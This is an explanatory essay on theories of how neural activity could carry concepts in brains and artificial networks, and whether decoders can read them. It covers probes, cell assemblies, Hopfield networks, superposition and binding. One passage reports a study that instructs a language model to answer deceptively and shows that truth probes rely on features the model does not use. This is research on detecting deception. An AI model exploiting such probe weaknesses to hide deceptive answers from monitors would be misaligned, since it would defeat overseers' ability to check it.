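# How patterns of neural activity might carry concepts, and whether they can be read from brains and artificial networks

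## What it means for neural activity to carry a concept

When a person thinks about a dog, or about justice, something in their brain activity makes the thought about that subject rather than another. The same puzzle arises for the internal activity of a computer program that writes sensibly about dogs. Neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists study how patterns of activity could carry concepts, and whether an outsider who knew the activity of every neuron could tell what the thinker is thinking about.

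There is no agreed theory of what it means for neural activity to carry a concept. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* asked neuroscience authors to define "neural representation" and received roughly as many definitions as replies. One respondent wrote, "We don't know how the brain represents." All but one agreed that a neural representation requires activity in the nervous system and something outside it that the activity is about.

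### Activity as a list of numbers

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells, and researchers usually measure its activity by how often it fires. An artificial neural network loosely imitates this with units that each hold a number. To compute a unit's number, the program multiplies the numbers of other units by the strengths of their connections to it, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer then holds a separate list of numbers for each token.

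An activity vector lists how active each recorded neuron or unit is at one moment. If three neurons fire 12, 0 and 40 times a second, their activity vector is (12, 0, 40), which is also a point in a space with three axes, one for each neuron. The space for a real recording has hundreds or thousands of axes.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) describes the simplest way to set up the problem for a network, which is to divide it at one layer. The part of the network up to that point turns an input s into a vector h(s), and the rest turns h(s) into an output. An outsider who wants to know what the network has encoded about the input at that stage has only h(s) to work from, and so do the later layers.

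### What counts as a concept

In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2022) treats concepts as parts that people can combine and recombine to build conscious, deliberate thoughts. When Darwin asked himself whether to marry, he used his concept of marriage, and he could have used the same concept to think about his neighbour's wedding or about divorce law.

*Decoding semantic representations in mind and brain* (Frisby, Halai and colleagues, 2023) describes two functions of concepts. They let people treat things as similar in kind even when they look quite different, such as a hummingbird and an ostrich. They also let people infer properties they can't see. For example, a student who sees a still picture of a parrot in a textbook will infer that it can fly.

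Shea restricts concepts to conscious thought, which makes it hard to compare brains with artificial networks, because every claim about a network's concepts would have to wait for a theory of consciousness. Under a looser definition that works for both, a concept is a reusable component of thought that sorts things into kinds and supports inferences about them.

Some psychologists use "concept" more broadly, for everything a person knows about a category. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, distinguishes that store of information from the component that the thinker manipulates, which gives access to the store. Only a small part of the store becomes active on any one occasion. Someone planning a walk with a dog and someone afraid of a dog's bite may share the component but little of the active information, so a pattern recorded in one situation may not help an observer recognize the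 concept in the other.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose a brain had ten neurons, each either on or off. In a local code, one neuron (or a few dedicated ones) stands for one concept. With one neuron per concept, the ten neurons can carry ten concepts. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If each concept is a different set of three neurons, the same ten neurons can carry (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 concepts. Each neuron takes part in 36 of them, so finding one neuron on narrows the concept down to 36 candidates.

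A sparse code is one in which only a small share of the neurons are active for any one concept. Three cells in ten is a fairly large share. Ten cells in a thousand would be sparse, and would still allow about 2.6 × 10²³ different patterns. A sparse code can also be distributed, meaning that each neuron helps to represent many concepts, even though few neurons are active for any one of them.

The extra capacity comes with ambiguity when two concepts are active together. Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 stand for "dog" and cells 4, 5 and 6 for "bone". A thought about a dog and a bone switches on all six, but ten different pairs of concepts would switch on exactly those six cells. In the local code, two active cells identify both concepts. Recordings are needed to find out whether real brains contain cells dedicated to single concepts, because the arithmetic does not settle it.

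Distributed codes also differ in how much a researcher can learn from a single neuron. Frisby and colleagues describe one possibility in which each unit stands for a property, such as being red or being able to fly, so the pattern for "cardinal" can be read one unit at a time. In another, single units mean nothing on their own, and all the information lies in the distances between patterns. For example, the pattern for "cardinal" is very close to the one for "goldfinch", fairly close to the one for "ostrich" and far from the one for "canoe".

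### Information, use and possible error

To carry a concept, neural activity must do more than carry information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes, but nobody supposes that the tree represents its age to itself. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that a pattern of neural activity represents something if its function is to convey information about it to later regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour.

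Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of neural activity to carry a concept. The activity must contain information about some property of the input. The system must use that information to perform its task. And the activity must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

Her toy example shows why we would want all three. BERT, an early language model, is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation can be true only if the model's activity carries information about parts of speech, later layers use this information, and the activity in this case led those layers to treat a noun as a verb.

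The condition about error requires more than correlation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, responded in just the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. If correlation were all that mattered, the region would be carrying perfectly good information about "faces or face-like things" and would never make a mistake. We can call its response to a socket an error only if we say that its job is to find faces. Saying so assigns a content to the activity, and evidence that the activity carries information and that the brain uses it may not be enough to justify that. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's strike at prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, they still debate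 what exactly that activity represents.

Not everyone requires that a representation could be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops possible error, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not mention them. Neuroscientists often leave it out too. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists four criteria common in the field. Activity should change with the feature (sensitivity), do so even when other features stay fixed (specificity), stay the same under irrelevant changes (invariance), and cause behaviour (functionality). The first three concern information, the last concerns use, and none requires that the activity could be wrong.

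Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not insist that they are necessary and sufficient. Still, the face example is a good reason to keep the third condition. Without it, we have little reason to say that the content of the activity is "face" rather than "face or socket", and anyone who claims to have read a concept is making a claim about that content. A representation, then, is a state that carries information about something, that the system uses to stand for that thing, and that can be wrong about it.

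### How a decoder can succeed on information alone

A decoder is a model that uses recorded activity to predict what someone perceived, said or thought. A probe is a small decoder, usually linear, trained to read one property from a network's activity. A decoder's success does not by itself show that the system represents the property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a case where that conclusion fails. They trained small language networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, nearly 70,000 pairs. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then froze the networks, fed them new sentences in both tenses, and trained a probe to tell past from present. Guessing would have scored 50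 percent. The probes scored between 78 and 83 percent, almost exactly what they scored on networks trained on mixed tenses. The probes had not simply memorised verbs, because they were tested on different verbs from those in their training.

Most of the information about tense seems to have come from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers for each word that the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. In networks that started from random word vectors, the probes' accuracy on tense dropped to between 60 and 63 percent. The past-tense networks therefore met the information condition but not the use condition. Someone who saw only the probe's score could easily have reported that the network works out tense to reason about sentences.

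Researchers prefer linear decoders partly to guard against mistakes of this kind. A linear decoder only takes a weighted sum of activities, which a single downstream neuron could plausibly do. The signals leaving the retina contain all the information needed to tell a cat from a chair, but a linear decoder will mostly fail on them because extracting that information takes extensive further processing. Success with a linear decoder is therefore evidence that the information is in a usable format, though the tense experiment suggests that a system may still not use it.

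In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it" the "decoder's dictum". They argue that it is false because even a linear decoder will exploit any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. In one brain-scanning study they cite, a decoder identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from area V5/MT, the region that specialises in motion, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

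### An active concept is not yet a belief

Shea points out that a concept expresses no claim about the world until it combines with other concepts into a complete thought. Darwin's concept of marriage was active while he was still deciding whether to marry. The same concept is active in someone who thinks marriage is outdated, someone who disagrees, and someone who has merely read the word. A decoder that recovered "marriage" from Darwin's brain would have identified only the topic of his thought.

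To identify a belief from the active concepts, an outsider would also need to know how those concepts fit together, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same ones, and whether the thinker accepts the resulting thought. Philosophers dispute what would settle these questions.

The distinction also affects how researchers can test for error. Merely having marriage in mind cannot be right or wrong, but applying a concept to a particular thing can be, as when someone mistakes a fox at dusk for a dog. Tests of misrepresentation therefore need cases like this, where a researcher knows what was there and can check whether the "dog" pattern appeared and whether behaviour followed it.

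### What an outsider can record

Nobody has a record of every neuron in a human brain, although the opening question assumed one. Electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the brain's cells. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, so each measurement averages over a great many neurons.

The ten-cell brain illustrates the limits of partial recording. Suppose an outsider can see only five of the ten cells, and one concept is active at a time. Under the local code, the outsider can identify five of the ten concepts for certain. Under the three-cell code, the outsider can identify only ten of the 120 concepts for certain, because only those have all three of their cells among the visible five. Each of the other 110 looks the same as at least four others.

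Coarse measurement also makes a decoder's successes and failures hard to interpret. Cells in the primary visual cortex that prefer the same edge orientation sit together in columns, on a scale of about two millimetres in humans. Ritchie and colleagues note that a typical voxel is larger than that, so it is somewhat mysterious why decoders can recover orientation from scans at all. Some proposed explanations involve quirks of how the scan samples the tissue. In the face-selective areas of the macaque brain, single-cell recordings show strong information about whose face the animal is seeing, but a decoder failed to recover this information from scans of the most forward of these areas.

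Showing that a brain uses some information is harder still. Baker and colleagues point out that stimulating or silencing brain tissue often affects whole regions, when the question is about particular cells or circuits. Researchers often rely on comparisons instead. In a 2007 experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, Williams and colleagues scanned people who were telling shapes apart. The team could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and a later one, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area, but not the early ones, decoding succeeded on trials where the person answered correctly and failed on trials where the person answered wrongly. This suggests that the later area guided the answers, but doesn't prove it, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

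Most of these obstacles disappear with an artificial network. Anyone who has its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) can read the value of every unit, rerun the same input under the same conditions, and change one value to see how the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this access to separate what a probe reads from what a model uses. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and recorded the activity vector at one layer just before each answer. They broke these vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activity vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in this case one with 16,384 entries. They ranked the features by how strongly a truth probe weighted them, and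 then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6 percent, and deleting random features changed it on 1 percent. These three effects fell in the same order in all five repetitions.

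*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found an even clearer difference between the features the probe used and those the model used in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the features that only the probe depended on changed none of the model's top predictions for any of four concepts.

No one can yet do anything like this with a living brain, where the same thought never recurs in exactly the same state. Even in a network, recording every unit does not give a complete list of the features. The dictionary that Tiwari and colleagues used rebuilt the original vectors with an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect, so they could not name or delete part of what the layer held.

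## Theories of how patterns of activity could carry concepts

A researcher who wants to find a concept in a recording needs some idea of what form it would take. Researchers have proposed that it might be a single cell, a group of cells that keep one another active, a direction in the space of activity vectors, or a pattern in the timing of pulses. These proposals differ most in how well they explain how people combine concepts into thoughts.

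### Cell assemblies

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb began with the puzzle of people who scored well on IQ tests after losing large parts of their brains. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after losing a prefrontal lobe, and a woman who had lost the right half of her cortex had an IQ of 115. Hebb proposed that adults keep the concepts they have already formed, even after an injury that would have stopped a child from forming them. He then had to explain what a concept could physically be if it can survive the loss of so many cells.

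Hebb proposed that when cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. If a child often looks at the same object, many of the same cells fire together each time and strengthen their connections. They slowly form a cell assembly, a scattered group of cells that can stay active briefly without further input. Hebb compared it to an irregular three-dimensional lattice. Activity in a simple ring of cells would die out within about a hundredth of a second, but a lattice offers many alternative routes, so he supposed that an assembly could stay active for as long as half a second.

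Later researchers often equate a concept with one assembly. Huyck and Passmore, for example, describe an assembly for "orange" that becomes active when a person sees an orange or merely thinks about one. Hebb himself described a concept as an irregular cycle of several assemblies that lasts perhaps one to ten seconds. The assemblies for "dog" might come from seeing, hearing and touching dogs. Activity in a large enough part of the cycle sets off the rest, so a bark can bring back the whole concept. The concept also has a stable core and a fringe that varies with the circumstances, which fits Shea's observation that people use only a little of what they know about dogs on any one occasion.

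In Hebb's theory, concepts combine by association. Two concepts may share an assembly, or both may partly excite a third concept that becomes fully active only when they occur together. Hebb called the resulting series of activities a phase sequence and identified it with the thought process. This explains how one thought leads to another, but it does much less to explain the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The concepts might become active in a different order, but the brain would still need some way to work out from that order who bit whom.

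The mechanism also had a flaw, which Milner (1957) pointed out in *The Cell Assembly*. Cells in Hebb's network only excite one another, so if a few extra cells fire, their signals add up and make every other cell easier to fire. Activity then grows until the whole network is firing as fast as it can. The network therefore has only two stable levels, "full on" and "full off". Milner's remedy was to add cells that inhibit their neighbours. If each active cell could fire ten others, activity would spread until inhibition blocked nine signals out of ten, and then hold steady. According to Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Hebb had worked out an idea of inhibitory connections by 1934 but later dropped it from his theory.

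Hebb expected the cells of one assembly to lie scattered among unrelated cells, so two different objects would activate the same brain regions but different cells within them. A scan that averages over thousands of cells might therefore show little difference between the objects, whereas a recording of many single cells should show a group that tends to fire together, even when the person sees only part of an object. Brown notes that researchers now use recordings from many electrodes to study how assemblies join into longer sequences.

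### Attractor networks

The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave a precise account of how a network could recall a whole pattern from a fragment. Each cell in his model is either on or off, and it is simplest to write these states as +1 and −1. To store a set of patterns, the modeller sets the strength of the connection between cells i and j to

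T_ij = Σ_s x_i(s) x_j(s),

where x_i(s) is the state of cell i in pattern s. No cell connects to itself. This is a version of Hebb's rule, because each pattern strengthens the connection between two cells that are in the same state and weakens it between two that are in opposite states. At random moments, each cell adds up its input, Σ_j T_ij x_j, and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative.

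If a network of four cells stores a single pattern for "dog", (+1, +1, −1, −1), the connection between cells 1 and 2 is +1, as is the one between cells 3 and 4, and the other four are −1. If the network starts with an error in the second cell, at (+1, −1, −1, −1), the input to that cell is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3, so it switches on. The inputs to the other three cells agree with their current states, so the network comes to rest at the stored pattern.

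Hopfield proved that a network of this kind always comes to rest somewhere. He defined a quantity called the energy,

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} T_ij x_i x_j,

which is low when the states of the cells agree with the connections between them. In the example, the energy is 0 at the start and −6 at the stored pattern. As long as the connection from i to j is as strong as the one from j to i, no switch can ever raise the energy. The network moves downhill until no single switch would lower the energy further. A stable state of this kind is an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin. On this theory, a concept is an attractor, and recalling it means settling into it.

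Some attractors are not memories. In the four-cell network, the reversed pattern (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has an energy of −6, although nobody stored it. Hopfield ran simulations with 30 cells and five stored patterns. About 85 percent of runs from random starting points ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, 5 percent ended very near one, and 10 percent ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". When the starting point differed from a stored pattern in five cells or fewer, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 percent of the time.

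Storing too many patterns ruins recall. Hopfield estimated the limit at about 0.15 patterns per cell. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of 0.138 for very large networks storing random patterns. At that limit the network still recalls each pattern with about 1.5 percent of the cells wrong, and beyond it recall fails abruptly. A network of 1,000 cells could store about 138 patterns with a few errors in each. Their formula for recall without errors gives about 72 patterns for the same network.

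These numbers are tiny compared with the number of patterns a network could display. A hundred on-off cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, but with Hopfield's rule they can reliably store only about 14 of them. Counting the possible patterns in a distributed code therefore overstates how many a network can remember, at least with this rule. However, *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* reports that networks trained by a different rule can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially.

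*Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* (2020) extends the idea to human knowledge. It describes a large basin for mammals, with smaller basins inside it for dogs, horses and donkeys. Typical mammals lie near the centre, and whales and platypuses near the edge. Brain damage should make the small basins shallower, starting with those of the least typical animals, so a patient who sees a donkey might say "horse" or just "animal". Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of concepts, make errors like these. This is decent evidence that similar concepts have similar patterns of activity, but weaker evidence for attractors, because other theories in which similar concepts have similar patterns could predict the same errors.

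Attractor networks are better at selecting one concept than at combining several. Hopfield's network, if started from a mixture of 60 percent of one stored pattern and 40 percent of another, will probably settle into the first, and the second will be lost. Settling into one pattern helps with recognising an animal in fog, but not with thinking about a dog and a bone together. A brain would need several networks, or stable states for whole combinations, to hold both. If brains use attractor networks, recordings should show activity converging on the same state from different starting points, and an ambiguous picture should lead to one interpretation or the other instead of a lasting blend.

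### Distributed representations and conceptual spaces

A Hopfield network treats its patterns as unrelated. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, focused on what happens when related concepts have overlapping patterns. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues argued that a distributed code produces this kind of generalisation automatically.

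Suppose that two units are active for every ape, and that each species has one further unit of its own. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adds 1 to the connection from each active unit to "likes onions". The chimpanzee pattern now gives "likes onions" a score of 3, and the gorilla pattern gives it 2, because the two patterns share two units. If the network then learns that gibbons dislike onions, it subtracts 1 from each connection used by the gibbon pattern. The score for gorillas falls to 0, but the score for chimpanzees stays at 1 because of their own unit, so the network now treats liking onions as specific to chimpanzees.

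Recall from a distributed code works much as it does in an attractor network. A partial description activates some units, which activate others until a stable pattern forms. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this leaves no sharp distinction between remembering and guessing, because a plausible pattern that fits several old memories can be as stable as a real memory. They also thought that distributed codes occur within specialised parts of the brain, so a concept need not involve the whole brain.

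In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) favoured compact codes, in which a fairly small group of neurons carries each concept. He doubted both extremes, in which a concept is carried by a single neuron or by all of them. The usual objection to single dedicated neurons is that about 100,000 neurons die every day, which ought to delete concepts at random. Feldman thought this weak, since three or five copies of each neuron would make losing a concept very unlikely. He was more troubled by the number of things to represent, because a brain might have a neuron for your grandmother but could hardly have a separate one for her at each age, in each outfit and in each position.

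In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors described concepts by the geometry of similarity and left open which neurons are involved. His spaces have axes such as hue, brightness, weight and pitch. A property such as "red" is a region in one of these spaces, and a concept such as "apple" combines regions for colour, shape, taste and other qualities, with some regions counting more than others. He proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions, so if two shades are both red, every shade on the straight line between them is red too.

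If people sort things by their nearest typical example, the resulting regions are convex. For example, if a typical cup is at (2, 2) and a typical bowl is at (6, 2), where the first number is width and the second is height, everything narrower than 4 is closer to the cup. The boundary is therefore a straight line, and both regions are convex. To combine concepts, Gärdenfors let one concept change the region that another picks out. "Red" covers a different range of colours in "red wine" than in "red skin" because it selects from the colours that wine or skin can have.

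This theory predicts that distances between activity vectors will match people's judgments of similarity, and that a stimulus halfway between two dogs will produce activity that still falls in the "dog" region. Testing these predictions requires knowing how patterns of activity correspond to hue, shape and the other axes. The theory does not specify this, because Gärdenfors placed his spaces at a level between neurons and language.

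### Superposition

If features are directions in the space of activity vectors, superposition lets a network hold more features than it has neurons. A space with n axes has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has room for more if they are only almost perpendicular. The idea entered AI research in its current form with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

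The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions chosen at random in a space with n axes typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. With that many neurons, one could pick a hundred billion directions at random, and probably no two would overlap by more than 0.1.

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features can interfere with one another. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature means multiplying the activity vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings gives the right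 answer. When A and B are both present, the activity vector is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activity vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

Superposition therefore depends on few features being present at once. When k features are fully active and their directions across n neurons are random, the error in each reading is typically about √(k/n). For 10,000 neurons, that is 0.1 with 100 active features and 0.5 with 2,500. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in small networks trained to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a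 pentagon.

This shows that training can produce superposition, but not that large networks or brains use it. If they do, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things, as the first neuron in the example is more active for A and less active for B and C. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and disagree about how to explain them. Anyone trying to read the concepts would have to look for directions instead of neurons, and rotating the axes would not help. Feldman made this point in 1986 when he rejected the argument that a distributed code is just a local code seen from another angle. A rotation can give each concept its own axis only if the concepts are independent, so there can be no more concepts than neurons. In superposition there are more concepts than neurons, which is why researchers have turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders.

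### The binding problem

In superposition, a network holds several features at once by adding their vectors. Addition loses information about which features belong together. Suppose a person sees a red square and a blue circle. Let red be (1, 0) and blue be (0, 1) on two colour neurons, and let square be (1, 1) and circle be (1, −1) on two shape neurons. The two objects together produce (1, 1) on the colour neurons and (2, 0) on the shape neurons. A blue square and a red circle produce the same activity. Keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem.

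One solution is a dedicated neuron for each combination, such as "red square". But ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would already require 1,000 neurons. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, uses the example of a big, yellow Volkswagen. A brain would have to set aside a neuron for it in advance or create one on the spot, and neither seems plausible for every combination a person might meet. The brain would need fewer neurons if each responded loosely to many combinations, because the overall pattern of activity could still tell the combinations apart.

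Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart suggested using separate groups of units for separate roles. For "chimpanzees like onions", one group represents whoever does the liking and another represents whatever they like, so swapping chimpanzees and onions produces different activity. However, the same animal has one pattern when it acts and another, in different units, when something acts on it. Someone who learned to read "chimpanzee" from the first group could not automatically read it from the second.

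### Binding with tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky offered a general method for representing structures as sets of roles and the things that fill them, called fillers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and holds each product in a separate unit. It then adds up the results for all the role-filler pairs to represent the whole structure.

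In the example with shapes and colours, let each shape be a role and each colour its filler. Red bound to square gives four products:

| | Square, first number (1) | Square, second number (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Red, first number (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red, second number (0) | 0 | 0 |

Read row by row, this is (1, 1, 0, 0). Blue bound to circle is (0, 0, 1, −1), so the whole scene is (1, 1, 1, −1). For a blue square and a red circle, the total is (1, −1, 1, 1). The two scenes now have different activity vectors.

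We can find the colour of the square in the first scene by multiplying each row by the square's vector, entry by entry, and adding the products. The first row gives (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2, and the second gives (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0. Dividing both sums by 2, the squared length of the vector for "square", gives (1, 0), which is red. The same steps with the circle's vector give (0, 1), which is blue.

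Recovery is exact here because the vectors for square and circle are perpendicular. If the two had length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, this method would return red plus a fifth of blue. Recovery is also possible under the weaker condition that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, according to Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The network then has to learn a separate readout for each role, using a different learning rule. Smolensky (1987) writes in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* that the method "saturates gracefully", meaning that larger structures cause gradual confusion instead of sudden failure.

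The main drawback is size. Fillers and roles with 100 numbers each need 10,000 units, and putting one structure inside another can raise that to a million. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which he published in the 1990s, avoid the growth by compressing the products back to the original length. The method arranges the products in a grid, adds those on each diagonal, and wraps around at the edges. For x = (1, 2, 0) and y = (0, 1, 3), the result is

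- (1 × 0) + (2 × 3) + (0 × 1) = 6
- (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (0 × 3) = 1
- (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 5

so the bound vector is (6, 1, 5), which still has three numbers. Because the compression throws information away, unbinding returns only a noisy version of the filler. The system must compare it with a list of known vectors and pick the closest. An attractor network could do this job, so the two theories fit together quite naturally.

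Both methods would make concepts harder to decode. If the vectors are long and random, Plate's vector for "red square" resembles neither "red" nor "square", so a researcher searching for the usual "red" direction would not find it. In the tensor example, the first and third units are equally active in both scenes, so someone who recorded only those two could learn that red and blue were present, but not which shape had which colour.

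### Binding by timing

Brains might instead bind features by firing the cells for them in synchrony, as the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981. The cells for "red" and "square" would fire together, and the cells for "blue" and "circle" would fire together a few milliseconds later. The brain would then not need a separate cell for each combination, even a new one. But this limits how many objects can be kept separate. If the cycle repeats 40 times a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, which leaves room for five objects if each needs its own five milliseconds.

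In 1989 Charles Gray and colleagues reported suggestive evidence from the visual cortex of cats. Two groups of cells that responded to different parts of the visual field fired in synchrony when one long bar moved across both. The synchrony was weaker for two separate bars moving the same way, and it disappeared when the bars moved in opposite directions. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the cells shared more input when there was only one bar.

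The main objection is that synchrony would at best label features that belong together. In *Synchrony Unbound* (1999), Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued that the theory does not explain the hard part, which is how the brain works out which features to group. They also doubted that cortical cells could detect this label, since each cell receives so many inputs that some will arrive together by chance. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* suggests that synchrony could instead help to direct attention, so finding it would not by itself be evidence of binding.

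If the theory is right, the usual recordings omit the timing that shows which color belongs to which shape. An activity vector of average firing rates would be identical for "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle", because the two would differ only in the exact times of the pulses.

### The language-of-thought dispute

Binding colours to shapes is a simple case of combining parts into a structured whole. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for the language-of-thought hypothesis, which holds that thoughts must have parts and a structure, much as sentences do. On this view, the same symbol for "John" occurs in the thought that John loves Mary and in the thought that Mary loves John, and the mind processes thoughts by rules that depend on their structure.

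Their main argument concerned what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected if thoughts are built from reusable symbols, but a network that learns a separate pattern for each thought could easily have one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore presented supporters of neural networks, known as connectionists, with a dilemma. Either their networks lack structured representations and cannot explain systematicity, or they have them and are merely a way to build a language of thought out of neurons.

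Hinton and colleagues had accepted something like the second option two years earlier. They presented distributed representations as one way to implement more abstract systems of symbols and rules, but insisted that the implementation matters. Recall from fragments and automatic generalisation need almost no extra machinery in a distributed code, but would have to be added separately to a theory stated only in symbols.

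Smolensky gave a more ambitious reply based on tensor products. A tensor product has structure, because one can recover each filler from its role, and a network that can bind John and Mary to their roles can also swap them. But the vectors for John and Mary are mixed across the same units, rather than being separate parts like the words in a sentence, and later processing acts on the whole vector at once. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that parts which are not literally present cannot cause anything. They added that a network could use tensor products without being systematic, so Smolensky had shown only that systematicity is possible and still needed to explain why it always occurs.

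Part of this dispute is now out of date. Current language models handle "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without difficulty, so a network can behave systematically, whether or not its architecture guarantees it. The remaining question is how networks do this internally. Fodor and McLaughlin's point about causes seems less convincing for a network, because a later layer can take the weighted sum that recovers "John" and respond to the result. Researchers can test whether a given network does so. How a network represents these sentences matters for reading thoughts, because a classical symbol would look the same wherever it occurred, whereas a filler in a tensor product can be recognised only by someone who also knows its role.

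### A speculative theory: reiteration

In a new philosophical account, *Semanticizing the brain*, Geerse suggests that neural representations work by "reiteration", meaning that each repeats part of the information in the representations it connects to. The smell of coffee, its taste, the concept of coffee and the sound of the word would each have their own group of neurons in a different system. Activity in one group can activate the others because their contents overlap. Roles such as "agent" and "patient" would also be concepts, in the same format as "coffee" or "dog".

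This is speculation, although it draws on experiments. In one study that Geerse describes, an animal's learned fear at first depended on cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and some weeks later on cells in the prefrontal cortex. This fits the idea that related information exists in several places, but it also fits many other theories of memory. Geerse acknowledges that it is unclear how concepts bind together, and suggests that some neurons might act as an index for a combination of them.

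Geerse notes that the prefrontal cells in the fear experiments might stand for a shock, pain, a threat, the setting where the shock occurred, or something that calls for freezing, and regards this looseness as a strength. But it also makes error hard to define, as with the face area and the electrical sockets. If the cells fire in a harmless place that resembles the one where the shock occurred, that is an error if they stand for a threat, but may not be if they stand for a place of that kind.

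### What to look for in a recording

Both the recording of neural activity and the method used to read concepts from it must suit the theory of how the activity carries them. Some theories require data that most experiments do not collect.

| If a concept is... | Look for... | The recording must include... |
|---|---|---|
| a dedicated cell | a cell that responds to the concept in every form and to little else | many other concepts, especially similar ones |
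| a cell assembly | a group that fires together and completes itself from a part | many single cells at the same time |
| a stable state | different starting points that converge on one pattern | activity over time, with unclear or incomplete stimuli |
| a region in a conceptual space | distances that match judgments of similarity | examples that fall between categories |
| a direction | a weighted sum of activity that rises when the concept is present | the concept in many different contexts |
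| one part of a bound structure | patterns that change with the pairing (tensor products) or cells that fire at the same moments (synchrony) | the same items in different pairings, with exact pulse times for synchrony |

These theories can be true together. A direction could carry "red", a product could bind it to "square", and an attractor network could remove noise from the result. A decoder that finds the direction would then identify the colour correctly but provide no information about the square.

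A researcher could test how the brain links colours to shapes by swapping the colours of two shapes while keeping the shapes in place. If the cells' average firing rates stay the same and only their timing changes, synchrony becomes more likely. If the rates change, the brain may be using products or cells dedicated to particular combinations, but some cells might also be responding to a colour at a particular location. To check for this, the researcher would also have to move the shapes. To distinguish products from dedicated cells, the researcher could work out the role and filler vectors from some pairings and use them to predict the activity for a pairing the person has never seen.

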